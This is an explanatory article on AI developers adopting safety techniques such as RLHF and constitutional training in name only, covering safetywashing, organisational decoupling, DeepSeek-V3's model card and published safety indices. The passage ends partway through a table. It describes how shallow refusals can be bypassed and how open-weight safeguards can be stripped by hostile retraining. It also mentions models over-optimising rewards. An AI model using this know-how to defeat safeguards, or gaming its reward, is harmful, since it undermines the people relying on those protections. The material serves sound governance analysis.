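# Adoption of AI safety techniques in name only

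## What does it mean to adopt a safety technique in name only?

A company adopts an AI safety technique in name only when it uses or cites the technique without the testing and decisions needed for it to reduce risk. The companies discussed here build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published many of the best-known methods for making these models safer, and any other developer can copy those methods or simply mention them. Suspicion therefore falls mainly on fast followers, which are developers that nearly match the leaders' capabilities some months later, largely by using published or copied methods.

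A developer that adopts a safety technique in name only can still truthfully claim to use it. Suppose two developers both announce "we used RLHF", meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. One developer then pays a team to spend a month trying to coax dangerous instructions out of the model, finds that one attempt in twenty succeeds, and delays the release until it has reduced that rate. The other buys a ready-made set of human preferences, mostly about which of two answers reads better, notes that its chatbot has become more agreeable, and releases it on the planned date. Both announcements are true, but a customer or civil servant who reads only those cannot tell the companies apart and will probably give both the same credit.

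### From training to model card

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as refining that base model for a particular use. RLHF is a post-training method in which people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer rewards the chatbot for answers that the separate model scores highly. In constitutional training, an AI judges answers against written principles, replacing some or all of the human judgements.

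Either technique can give a model safeguards, which are anything that stops it from giving harmful help. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers. How strong safeguards need to be depends on what someone could do by misusing the model. Developers assess this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These tests are only as good as their elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. The developer may report or omit all this in the model card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its training, performance, limits and tests.

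Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access, while others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. A filter on the developer's servers is not included in the download, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can remove the safeguards of a released model relatively easily. Its priorities therefore include testing for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to cause harm. An open-weight developer that tests only the finished chatbot has not tested the altered versions that its most worrying users will run.

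### Four steps of adoption

Between the bare mention of a technique and a real reduction in risk lie four steps:

1. The developer cites the technique.
2. It applies the technique to safety, and not only to making the product pleasant or capable.
3. It tests whether the technique had the intended effect.
4. It lets the results change a decision, such as when to release the model, in what form, or whether to release it at all.

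A developer can cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in one sentence, but RLHF is a general tool, and using it does not necessarily mean applying it to safety. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) classifies it as a way of adapting a model to a domain, such as following instructions, and not as a method that guarantees safety. What the model learns depends on what the raters compared. If ten thousand comparisons concern style and computer code and fifty concern requests for poisons, the developer has used RLHF but has hardly used it for safety. The raters may not even be human, since Spelda and Stritecky note that developers often have existing models do the ranking to save money. That can be a sensible choice, and constitutional training is built on it, but someone who takes "human feedback" literally will picture something else.

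Testing can also be adopted in name only. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets the desired specifications. How much this does for safety depends largely on those specifications. A firm can run a hundred tests of mathematics and coding without testing whether the model will help someone poison another person. Even a safety test is weak if the tester asks once, gets a refusal and records a pass.

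In 2025, several developers gave a fairly clear public example of test results affecting decisions. They added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. They would have had less reason to do so if the results had been reassuring.

Written rules are weaker evidence of the fourth step than they seem. A developer may publish a safety framework, which sets out which test results require which protections or forbid release. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows its chief executive to override safety recommendations. The paper rightly distinguishes what such a document claims from what it permits. OpenAI is a leader, so this weakness is not limited to companies that copy others. A permissive rule does not prove that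 decisions are lax, since the chief executive may never use the power to override. But an outsider cannot conclude that a company has taken the fourth step just because it has a rule that its chief executive may set aside.

Decisions are also the hardest part for outsiders to see. When a model ships on schedule, they can't tell whether the tests found no problems or nobody would have acted on the results whatever they were. They can learn more from a delay, a restricted release or an added safeguard.

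A developer that stops before testing, or that tests but would never act on the results, has adopted the technique in name only. How much testing is enough depends on what the model can do. A small model that could not help anybody build a weapon needs little weapons testing, but the same limited effort on a model close to the frontier leaves a real danger unexamined. The question therefore matters more for fast followers than for hobbyists, because a fast follower's models are by definition close to the leaders' in capability and so presumably pose many of the same risks.

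### When thin adoption becomes cover

Thin adoption of a safety technique does not by itself deceive anyone. Calling it cover is a more serious charge, which applies only when a developer makes a public claim about safety, does little in practice to support it, and uses the claim to gain trust, sales or lighter regulation.

Spelda and Stritecky come close to making this charge against the whole industry. They argue that companies cannot offer the guarantees policymakers ask for, because no available combination of training and testing can supply them. In their account, the public and regulators have accepted safety claims more because they see models being routinely aligned and tested than because of what the tools can deliver. The argument is conceptual and can't be used to judge which companies behave better. But it does explain why companies are tempted to adopt techniques in name only,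 since a company that earns trust through the visible routine can save money on the parts nobody sees.

A case counts as cover only if all three elements are present. Suppose a developer publishes its weights with a long technical report on coding scores that doesn't mention safety. This may well be reckless, but the developer has made no safety claim that could be hollow. (It may also have tested carefully and kept the results to itself, so silence is poor evidence either way.) Suppose instead that the developer mentions RLHF in an appendix, has done almost nothing with it for safety, and never brings it up with a customer or an official. That is adoption in name only, but it is not cover. Or suppose the claim is backed by solid practice. The developer tested thoroughly, fixed what it found, and published the numbers, but a week after release a teenager still got the model to do something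 dreadful. That is an honest failure, and calling it cover would penalize the developer for looking for problems.

Cases caused by a shortage of staff are harder to judge. A start-up with three safety engineers may intend to test each model but run out of time before release. If its sales team still tells hospitals that the model is "aligned using state-of-the-art methods", all three elements are present, although nobody set out to mislead. This counts as cover under the definition used here, because the hospitals are misled just as much whatever the engineers intended. Deliberate deceit is worse, but it is a separate accusation that needs evidence about what people inside the company knew.

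Lizka Vaintrob's 2023 post *Beware safety-washing* cites a useful scale from a magazine article about companies that exaggerate their AI ethics. It runs from companies that mislead out of ignorance, through those that fell short of good intentions and those that stretch the truth, to those that brazenly lie. A patient outsider can often establish what a company claimed and some of what it did, but placing the company on the scale usually takes internal documents or a former employee willing to talk.

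### The word "safetywashing"

"Safetywashing" is a recent word that people now use in at least four ways. It is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company or product look less harmful to the environment than it is. In a post on safetywashing, Vaintrob traces the older term to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment and saved money on laundry.

A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed the term "safetywashing" for the AI equivalent of greenwashing. The concern was that a growing field with money and prestige to hand out gives people a reason to present themselves or their projects as more helpful to alignment than they are. The example was a start-up that described teaching AI to operate every kind of software as the safest route to general intelligence.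 The people at risk of being fooled were mostly insiders, such as researchers choosing an employer or donors choosing a cause.

Vaintrob defines safety-washing more broadly than the earlier post did, as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it is not. Typical forms include choosing whichever safety approach is most convenient, using "safety" to mean that a model is not rude or biased, and showing off a safety team that has little power. Vaintrob grants that some of this may be better than nothing. But if the label alone wins approval, a company loses its reason to do the expensive work behind it, which matters a great deal for fast followers.

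*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) took a word that had been used about companies and applied it to capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A follower could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and accurately report a better safety score.

*Safety Washing*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further and applies the term even where no one is doing the washing. It defines safety washing as the systematic overestimation of a model's safety by the field's current evaluation methods. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary distribution shift (a model meeting inputs unlike those it met in training), lists five mechanisms that produce it, and offers auditors an index for scoring it. It also presents the term as new, though the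 word was already four years old, which perhaps shows how little connection there has been between these discussions.

These differences can affect whether an accusation of safety washing holds. A company that runs every standard test, believes the results and publishes them in full would not be safety washing by the 2022 standard, but could be by the 2026 standard. A company that advertises an untested chatbot as "safe" is clearly safety washing in Vaintrob's sense, but the two benchmark papers have little bearing on the case because there are no scores to misread. The most useful general meaning is a slightly looser version of Vaintrob's: presenting work or a product as safer, or more about safety, than it is. Cover is one form of this, in which the thing presented is a recognised technique and the presenter benefits.

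### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied this kind of behaviour for decades. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations have the same departments, programmes and procedures, even where these do little for the work, because having them confers legitimacy. Once society regards a technique as what a proper organisation does, using it "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not it is effective. A firm needs No Smoking signs regardless of whether anyone enforces them. It commissions econometric forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and let managers show after a failure that they followed a prudent procedure. A paragraph on RLHF in a model card can likewise make a developer look responsible, whether or not the technique is effective.

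Meyer and Rowan called the gap between formal structure and daily activity decoupling. They expected it most where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Customers and governments can inspect and discredit a bad car much more easily than they can discredit a high school graduate. A language model seems to fall into both categories, since a buyer can learn in an afternoon whether it writes working code but has no practical way to learn whether it would help a stranger grow a pathogen. One would therefore expect a company to control its model's coding performance tightly and its safety loosely.

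Organisations are slow to close the gap between their stated and actual practices, because a serious inspection would put it on record. They keep evaluation to a minimum or make it ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies help them do this, often accepting credentials at face value because checking is troublesome. Something similar happens when a procurement officer ticks a box marked "aligned with human feedback" and asks nothing more.

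Adopting a technique in name only need not be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that such ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent", because the people who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. In later fieldwork, *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, some deliberately and others without intending to. A proven gap between an AI developer's policy and its conduct is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not establish the motive.

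Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. The familiar one is policy without practice, as when an AI developer publishes a framework that promises weapons-related tests before every release and then releases a model before anyone has run them.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco. The interviews covered strategic plans, a business tool that funders had begun to demand, and 80 leaders discussed their plans in enough detail to classify. In 24 of those cases, the charity had a plan that changed nothing in its daily work. Some directors could not find the plan, and the director of a youth centre thought it useful because other people wanted it. Leaders did not always lack the will to follow their plans. The head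 of an infertility support group recalled making ambitious decisions and then discovering that there was no money to hire anyone to carry them out. Charities differ from AI companies, so the 24 in 80 figure can't be used to estimate how many developers neglect their own policies, but the mechanism carries over. In 71 of the 80 cases, leaders gave a short-term, practical reason for planning, often to do with funding, and a developer whose customers or regulators ask for evidence of "alignment" is in much the same position.

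Bromley and Powell thought the other form, practice without result, was more common and more consequential. Here the organisation does what its policy promises, but the activity does little for the goal. In the charity study, 49 of the 80 organisations fell into this category, which the researchers call symbolic implementation, because planning had become part of their regular work. The label is somewhat harsh, since the classification was based on what leaders said about their routines, not on whether clients were better off. This form of decoupling has the same problem more generally, because people measure the activity when its link to the purpose is unclear.

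An AI developer in this position does train its model with RLHF on harmful requests, employ a safety team, and fill in a model card for each release, but the model still gives in to a persistent attacker or loses its safeguards after someone downloads and retrains it. Whether this is adoption in name only depends on whether the developer would find out. If it tests hard enough to discover the failure and is prepared to act on it, it has made a sincere effort that fell short. If it takes the completed procedure as proof of safety and looks no further, it has stopped at the second step.

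Busyness is one symptom of a practice that doesn't achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell list three consequences of such practices: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the organisation's core goals. In an AI company, that might mean more committees, a new version of the safety framework every year, and engineers who spend weeks writing reports when they could be attacking the model. Stricter enforcement might not help. A regulator can force a company to carry out its stated policy, but if the rule requires the technique and not the outcome, the company will put its effort into showing that it uses the technique.

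Researchers who study corporate responsibility have faced the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) includes a call for researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out their social and environmental programmes to studying how those programmes affect society and the environment. The equivalent for a language model is to shift from checking whether the developer ran RLHF to testing how the model behaves when somebody tries hard to misuse it.

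## Why does using RLHF or constitutional training not show that a model is safe?

RLHF and constitutional training both push a model towards answers that score well on a measure the developer chooses. An outsider who knows only the method's name does not know what the developer rewarded, how strongly, or whether the finished model still refuses a dangerous request when someone presses it.

### How RLHF works

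*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which was good at continuing a text, into InstructGPT, which does what the user asks. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples, producing a starting model.

Next came the comparisons. The model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them, which yields a pile of pairs (nine answers make 36). A separate network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a number, so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher one. If $r(x,y)$ is the number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is taken to be

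$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The researchers adjusted the reward model until these probabilities matched the contractors' choices as well as possible. The match was rough. The reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had learned from, and about 70% for other contractors. But people are not very consistent either, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

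In the last stage the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the score. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, a chatbot that chases its score too hard can end up writing text that scores well and that nobody would want. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training maximises the average of

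$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. If the chatbot has become ten times likelier to give some answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and $\beta$ sets how much reward that costs. (The final InstructGPT models had one more term, which rewarded them for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had made them worse at some standard language tasks.)

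The term $r$ in the formula stands for whatever the contractors preferred, and no term refers to safety. Where the goals conflicted during training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first. It asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible. Training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and Ouyang and colleagues named this as perhaps their models' greatest limitation. They also wrote that alignment techniques "are not a panacea" for safety problems. A developer that copied this recipe faithfully could announce that it had used RLHF, even though its model would probably help with most dangerous requests.

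The developer would also have had good commercial reasons to use RLHF. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3. The InstructGPT paper rightly counts this low cost as good news, since developers are more likely to adopt a cheap technique. But a company with no interest in safety would also use RLHF, because it is cheap and customers like the result. Careful and careless developers are about equally likely to use it, so learning that a developer used it should hardly change anyone's opinion of how careful that developer is.

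### How constitutional training works

Constitutional training is more plausibly a safety technique than RLHF, because it was originally meant to make models harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them.

The researchers started their first phase with a chatbot trained by RLHF only to be helpful. They gave it about 183,000 prompts, most of them written by a language model, that were designed to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the chatbot to point out what was harmful in each answer and to rewrite it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The rewritten answer advises against doing this because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers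 repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second phase, the new model gives two answers to each provocative prompt. An AI judge reads both alongside one of the principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, and gives a probability that each is better. These judgements replace those of human raters for one part of $r$, and go into a reward model together with human judgements about helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF, including the kind of objective and the penalty for drift.

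Anthropic then tested the models by having crowdworkers talk to them and make more than 18,000 comparisons between their answers. At a given level of helpfulness, the crowdworkers found the constitutional models less harmful than the models trained on human feedback. The original paper therefore contains a technique, a safety purpose and a test of the result, but a developer that cites it may have adopted only the technique.

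The same experiments show that RLHF's effect on safety depends on what the developer rewards. When Anthropic ran RLHF using only human judgements of helpfulness, the estimated harmfulness of the model's answers to 64 provocative prompts rose during training, whereas it fell for models whose reward included harmlessness. Yet "trained with RLHF" describes both the helpful-only model and the model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness.

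Small changes in what raters prefer can also matter. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, so the assistant learned to be evasive. Even a reward for harmlessness can produce bad behavior if training continues too long. Some over-trained constitutional models were excessively harsh, and others added assurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to hostile questions. A rising reward during training therefore can't replace a test of the model, because training is designed to raise that reward.

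Bai and colleagues expected that their method could also change a model's writing style, tone or personality. A developer could therefore write 16 principles about crisp prose and polite greetings, follow every step above, and correctly call the result constitutional training. Bai and colleagues also warned that, by reducing the need for human feedback, the method makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested. This risk seems particularly relevant to fast followers, who are short of time and can take the method ready-made.

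### A worked example

Many developers want several things from an answer and have to decide how much each counts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper on scoring answers against written criteria, recommends covering criteria such as accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and giving the more important ones more weight. Whether a model learns to refuse a dangerous request can depend entirely on those weights.

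The following numbers are invented. Suppose a user asks for instructions for making a poison. An answer that complies scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness (it is at least polite) and 1 for safety. The developer gives safety a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and helpfulness the rest, so the reward is

$$r = (1-w)\times\text{helpfulness} + w\times\text{safety}$$

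Complying then earns $0.9(1-w)$ and refusing earns $0.1(1-w)+w$. Refusing earns more only if $1.8w > 0.8$, which means that $w$ must exceed about 0.44.

| Safety weight $w$ | Reward for complying | Reward for refusing | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | complying |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | complying |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | refusing |

Developers using any of these weights can truthfully say "we used RLHF". The developer using a weight of 0.2 can also truthfully say that safety was part of the reward, even though its training pushes the model towards handing over the instructions.

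Even the developer with a weight of 0.5 may get a model that rarely refuses, because of the drift penalty. The objective is highest when the chatbot's probability of giving each answer is proportional to the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $w=0.5$, the odds of refusing are thus the starting odds times $e^{0.1/\beta}$. If the starting model refuses one such request in a hundred, the fully trained model refuses fewer than three in a hundred when $\beta$ is 0.1, and about sixty when $\beta$ is 0.02. Real training only approximates this maximum, and real requests have more than two possible answers, but the model's behaviour still depends on the weight, the penalty and the starting model. An outsider would need to know all three to predict that behaviour from the training, and the statement "we used RLHF" includes none of them.

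Developers may set $w$ implicitly, through the instructions they give raters and the mix of data they collect, rather than write down a single value. OpenAI in effect set it near zero for harmful requests in the InstructGPT work by putting helpfulness first. Anthropic trained its constitutional reward model on 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 about helpfulness. The share of harmlessness comparisons is not $w$, but it shows that harmlessness was a large part of what Anthropic was training for.

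### DeepSeek-V3 and the constitution

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models of the time on many benchmarks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains a short passage on constitutional AI, which makes it a good case for examining how much evidence of safety such a citation provides.

The passage appears under the heading "Self-Rewarding". A program can check whether a mathematics answer is right or whether code runs, but not whether a short story is good. For tasks like the story, DeepSeek says that it used "the constitutional AI approach", citing Bai and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3's own votes as the feedback. It reports "notable alignment effects" and a significant improvement in "subjective evaluations", and adds that further constitutional inputs can steer the model in the direction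 they set. DeepSeek does not print the principles or say what they were about.

The rest of the report also contains no results on how harmful the model's own answers are. DeepSeek tested the chat model on general knowledge, long documents, following instructions, coding, mathematics and Chinese. It also ran two open-ended tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another AI compares answers to fairly ordinary requests. DeepSeek-V3 beat every model in the comparison on both. The limitations DeepSeek acknowledges in the report are the model's speed and the amount of hardware needed to run it.

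The "Safety" column in one table of DeepSeek's report gives scores from RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other answers. DeepSeek-V3 scores 87.0, or 89.5 when it takes the majority of several votes, against 91.1 for the better of two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores suggest that DeepSeek-V3 can usually recognise the safer of two answers, but they don't show which answer it would give. In 2022, Anthropic also tested its models as judges, on 438 comparisons, before using them for training, and then measured the behaviour of the trained models. DeepSeek's report includes a similar test of judging but no comparable measurement of behaviour.

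There is some reason to think DeepSeek borrowed a safety label. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* is known for its work on harmlessness. A reader who sees "constitutional" and "alignment" within a few lines of each other, with no list of principles to correct the impression, could easily conclude that DeepSeek had trained its model to be harmless and found that this worked.

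The more ordinary reading fits the text better, though. The passage discusses where rewards come from and never mentions safety or harm. The improvement it reports is in subjective evaluations, as one would expect from training for better writing and conversation. Elsewhere the report describes aligning the model with "human preferences", so "alignment effects" need not refer to safety. The heading also has a precedent unconnected with harmlessness. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that judged its own answers during training, and reports that it became better at both following instructions and judging. DeepSeek's report doesn't cite that paper, but the idea was evidently in circulation. Researchers are also supposed to cite the source of a published method they use, so DeepSeek was right to cite Bai and colleagues even if its training wasn't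 aimed at safety.

On this document alone, the charge that DeepSeek used the passage as cover fails, and the case is closer to one of silence about safety. DeepSeek could describe safety training when it chose to, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a separate safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Anyone who cites the passage as evidence that DeepSeek-V3 is safe is claiming something that DeepSeek didn't. If the company itself used the passage that way with customers or officials, this conclusion would change.

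### Shallow refusals

Even if a developer rewards refusals heavily and its model refuses dangerous requests, those refusals may be fragile. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once an answer begins with an apology and "I can't", the rest of the refusal follows almost automatically. Training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens.

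*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a model's answer. The study used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 models because their safety training was closest to that of the leading proprietary models. If something keeps such a model from opening with a refusal, safety training has little effect on the rest of the answer. The researchers linked this weakness to several kinds of attack. Gemma and Llama 2 had more rigorous safety training than most open models, so a shallow refusal doesn't prove that a developer was careless, since a sincere effort can also produce one.

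Later research has found ways to extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed 200 unsafe answers, token by token. Across all the tokens measured, the staged method suppressed them about three times as strongly as DPO. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of standard training has typically faded, average suppression was 3.3 with DPO and 9.0 with the staged method.

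A model can also keep writing a harmful answer when its internal states indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal states of models partway through harmful answers. Those states distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer, but the signal was weak at the tokens the model was writing. It became clear when the researchers inserted a marker of the kind that normally opens the assistant's turn. This gives people building safeguards a useful signal. But a model's ability to recognise harm does not guarantee that it will stop, which is a reason to be careful with results like DeepSeek-V3's RewardBench score.

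### Inherited refusals

A model may also refuse dangerous requests even though its developer did no safety work. Fast followers can save a lot of work by training on another model's answers, a practice known as distillation. For example, a follower might collect half a million answers from a leading chatbot, mostly about code, homework and travel, but including a few thousand refusals of dangerous requests. The follower's model would learn to imitate the refusals along with everything else. It might even use the same apologetic phrases, though nobody at the company had written a safety principle, hired a rater to judge harm or tried to get harmful answers out of the model.

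*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Many such models were shaped by other systems, through synthetic training data, imitation of another model's preferences or feedback from an AI judge. Developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard way, which the paper calls a "hidden heritage problem". People who build on a model therefore cannot tell whether its safety behaviour, or even its style of refusing, comes from its developer or from an earlier system.

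DeepSeek-V3 shows how ordinary it is to train a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek used its previous model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write the training answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them for accuracy. If DeepSeek-V2.5 declined some requests, DeepSeek-V3 could have learned to decline them too. Those refusals would have come from DeepSeek's own earlier work, but when a developer trains on answers from a competitor's model, any safety work behind the refusals was done by the competitor.

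Refusals that a follower's model inherits from a leading developer's model are still useful, since they can keep someone from getting a poison recipe. But the follower may not know which refusals its model has inherited. The leading developer presumably chose which dangers to cover and tested the boundaries, but the follower has only the examples that happened to be in its data, which may omit dangers nobody asked about. Further training may also weaken the refusals. Anthropic's helpful-only model became more harmful as training continued, and a follower that trains its model purely for helpfulness could weaken refusals it didn't know about and would notice only if it tested for them.

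Chae and colleagues propose that developers of open-weight models publish a "safety card" listing the earlier models and synthetic data that shaped a system, where its alignment came from, and how it behaved in safety tests. With that information, a buyer could tell which company's training led the system to refuse a request.

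## What do fast followers claim, and what testing do they publish?

Few developers publish anything like the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose, and many fast followers write little about safety at all. The five companies compared here are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba from China, Mistral from France, and Meta from the United States. Several of them have made too few safety claims to be fairly accused of making hollow ones, and DeepSeek has even published its own unflattering safety results.

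### What the model cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, and 106 (21.2%) had a use policy, which lists things people may not do with the model.

The 75.2% is weak evidence of testing, because safety sections often consist of a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out how the developer tested, what went wrong and what kind of attack defeats the safeguards. A buyer can't check such a warning or learn much from it. The researchers also searched the cards for safety terms, and for 256 models they found at least one term about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Developers may not have tested all 256 for help with weapons, since a keyword search also counts a card that says "we have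 not tested for biological risks".

Within the sample, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a model card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many safety terms, while Alibaba's cards for its Qwen models tended to contain few, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's varied widely. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and including them would have raised the share with a use policy to about 40%. The stricter count seems right, since a policy that downloaders never see is unlikely to restrain them.

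Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked for safeguards that still matter once a stranger has the weights. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released models in 2025, picked the most downloaded model or model family from each, and recorded how much its documentation contained about five things:

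- removing dangerous material from the training data;
- training the model to resist tampering, such as retraining by someone who wants to strip out its refusals;
- testing the model after such tampering;
- releasing it in stages;
- making copies traceable.

Six of the ten developers mentioned safety-related work on their data, in passages ranging from one sentence to a full section. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, which it ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss before release. No developer mentioned any of the other three categories. Alibaba wrote one to three sentences on data for Qwen3, as did Google for Gemma 3. DeepSeek mentioned none of the five categories for DeepSeek-R1, and neither did Z.ai for GLM-4.5.

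Casper and colleagues warn that these blanks, which mean "no mention", do not show that a developer did nothing, and they did not judge the quality of what developers reported. They also left out filters and ordinary safety training, because these work in much the same way for closed models or because anyone who downloads the model can switch them off. DeepSeek-R1 therefore has an empty row despite its long safety appendix, and Alibaba gets no credit for Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model it released to accompany Qwen3.

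The methods may also be too immature for developers to have much to report. According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper-resistant training stops working after several hundred steps of hostile retraining. This is a fair excuse for not using such training but a weaker one for not testing, because a developer can retrain its own model on harmful examples and see what happens. An attacker may be able to do the same in minutes for tens of dollars.

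Removing dangerous material from the training data suits an open-weight model better, because what the model never learned is also missing from every downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked well in some studies when researchers removed material on whole scientific fields, such as dangerous biology. They consider it an open question whether it can work for abilities, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones. Repairing a flaw in a program requires finding it first, which is also much of the work of attacking the program.

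### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares individual companies in more detail. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

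The institute's own priorities affect some of the scores. A company can lose marks for not endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe, or for not answering the institute's 35-question survey. Meta, Z.ai and the three leaders answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Both indicators fall under information sharing, so they should not affect the grades for risk assessment.

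The index's reliance on public evidence matters more because, as the institute acknowledges, it makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. In the risk assessment domain, the grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would probably get the same F as one that had never tested.

Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Nationality does not explain the order very well. Mistral, the only European company, came last, but of the three companies with failing grades, one is American, one Chinese and one European.

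The grading sheets behind these scores are more useful than the scores because they list what each company had published about a particular model. They cover dangerous-capability evaluations in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation. The table gives the entries for the five followers in the index. The index leaves out others, such as Moonshot in China and Amazon in the United States.

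| Developer and model | Biological and chemical tests | Cyber tests | Outside testing before release | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed results | Detailed results | Eight organisations | D+ |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One capability score | None commissioned | F |
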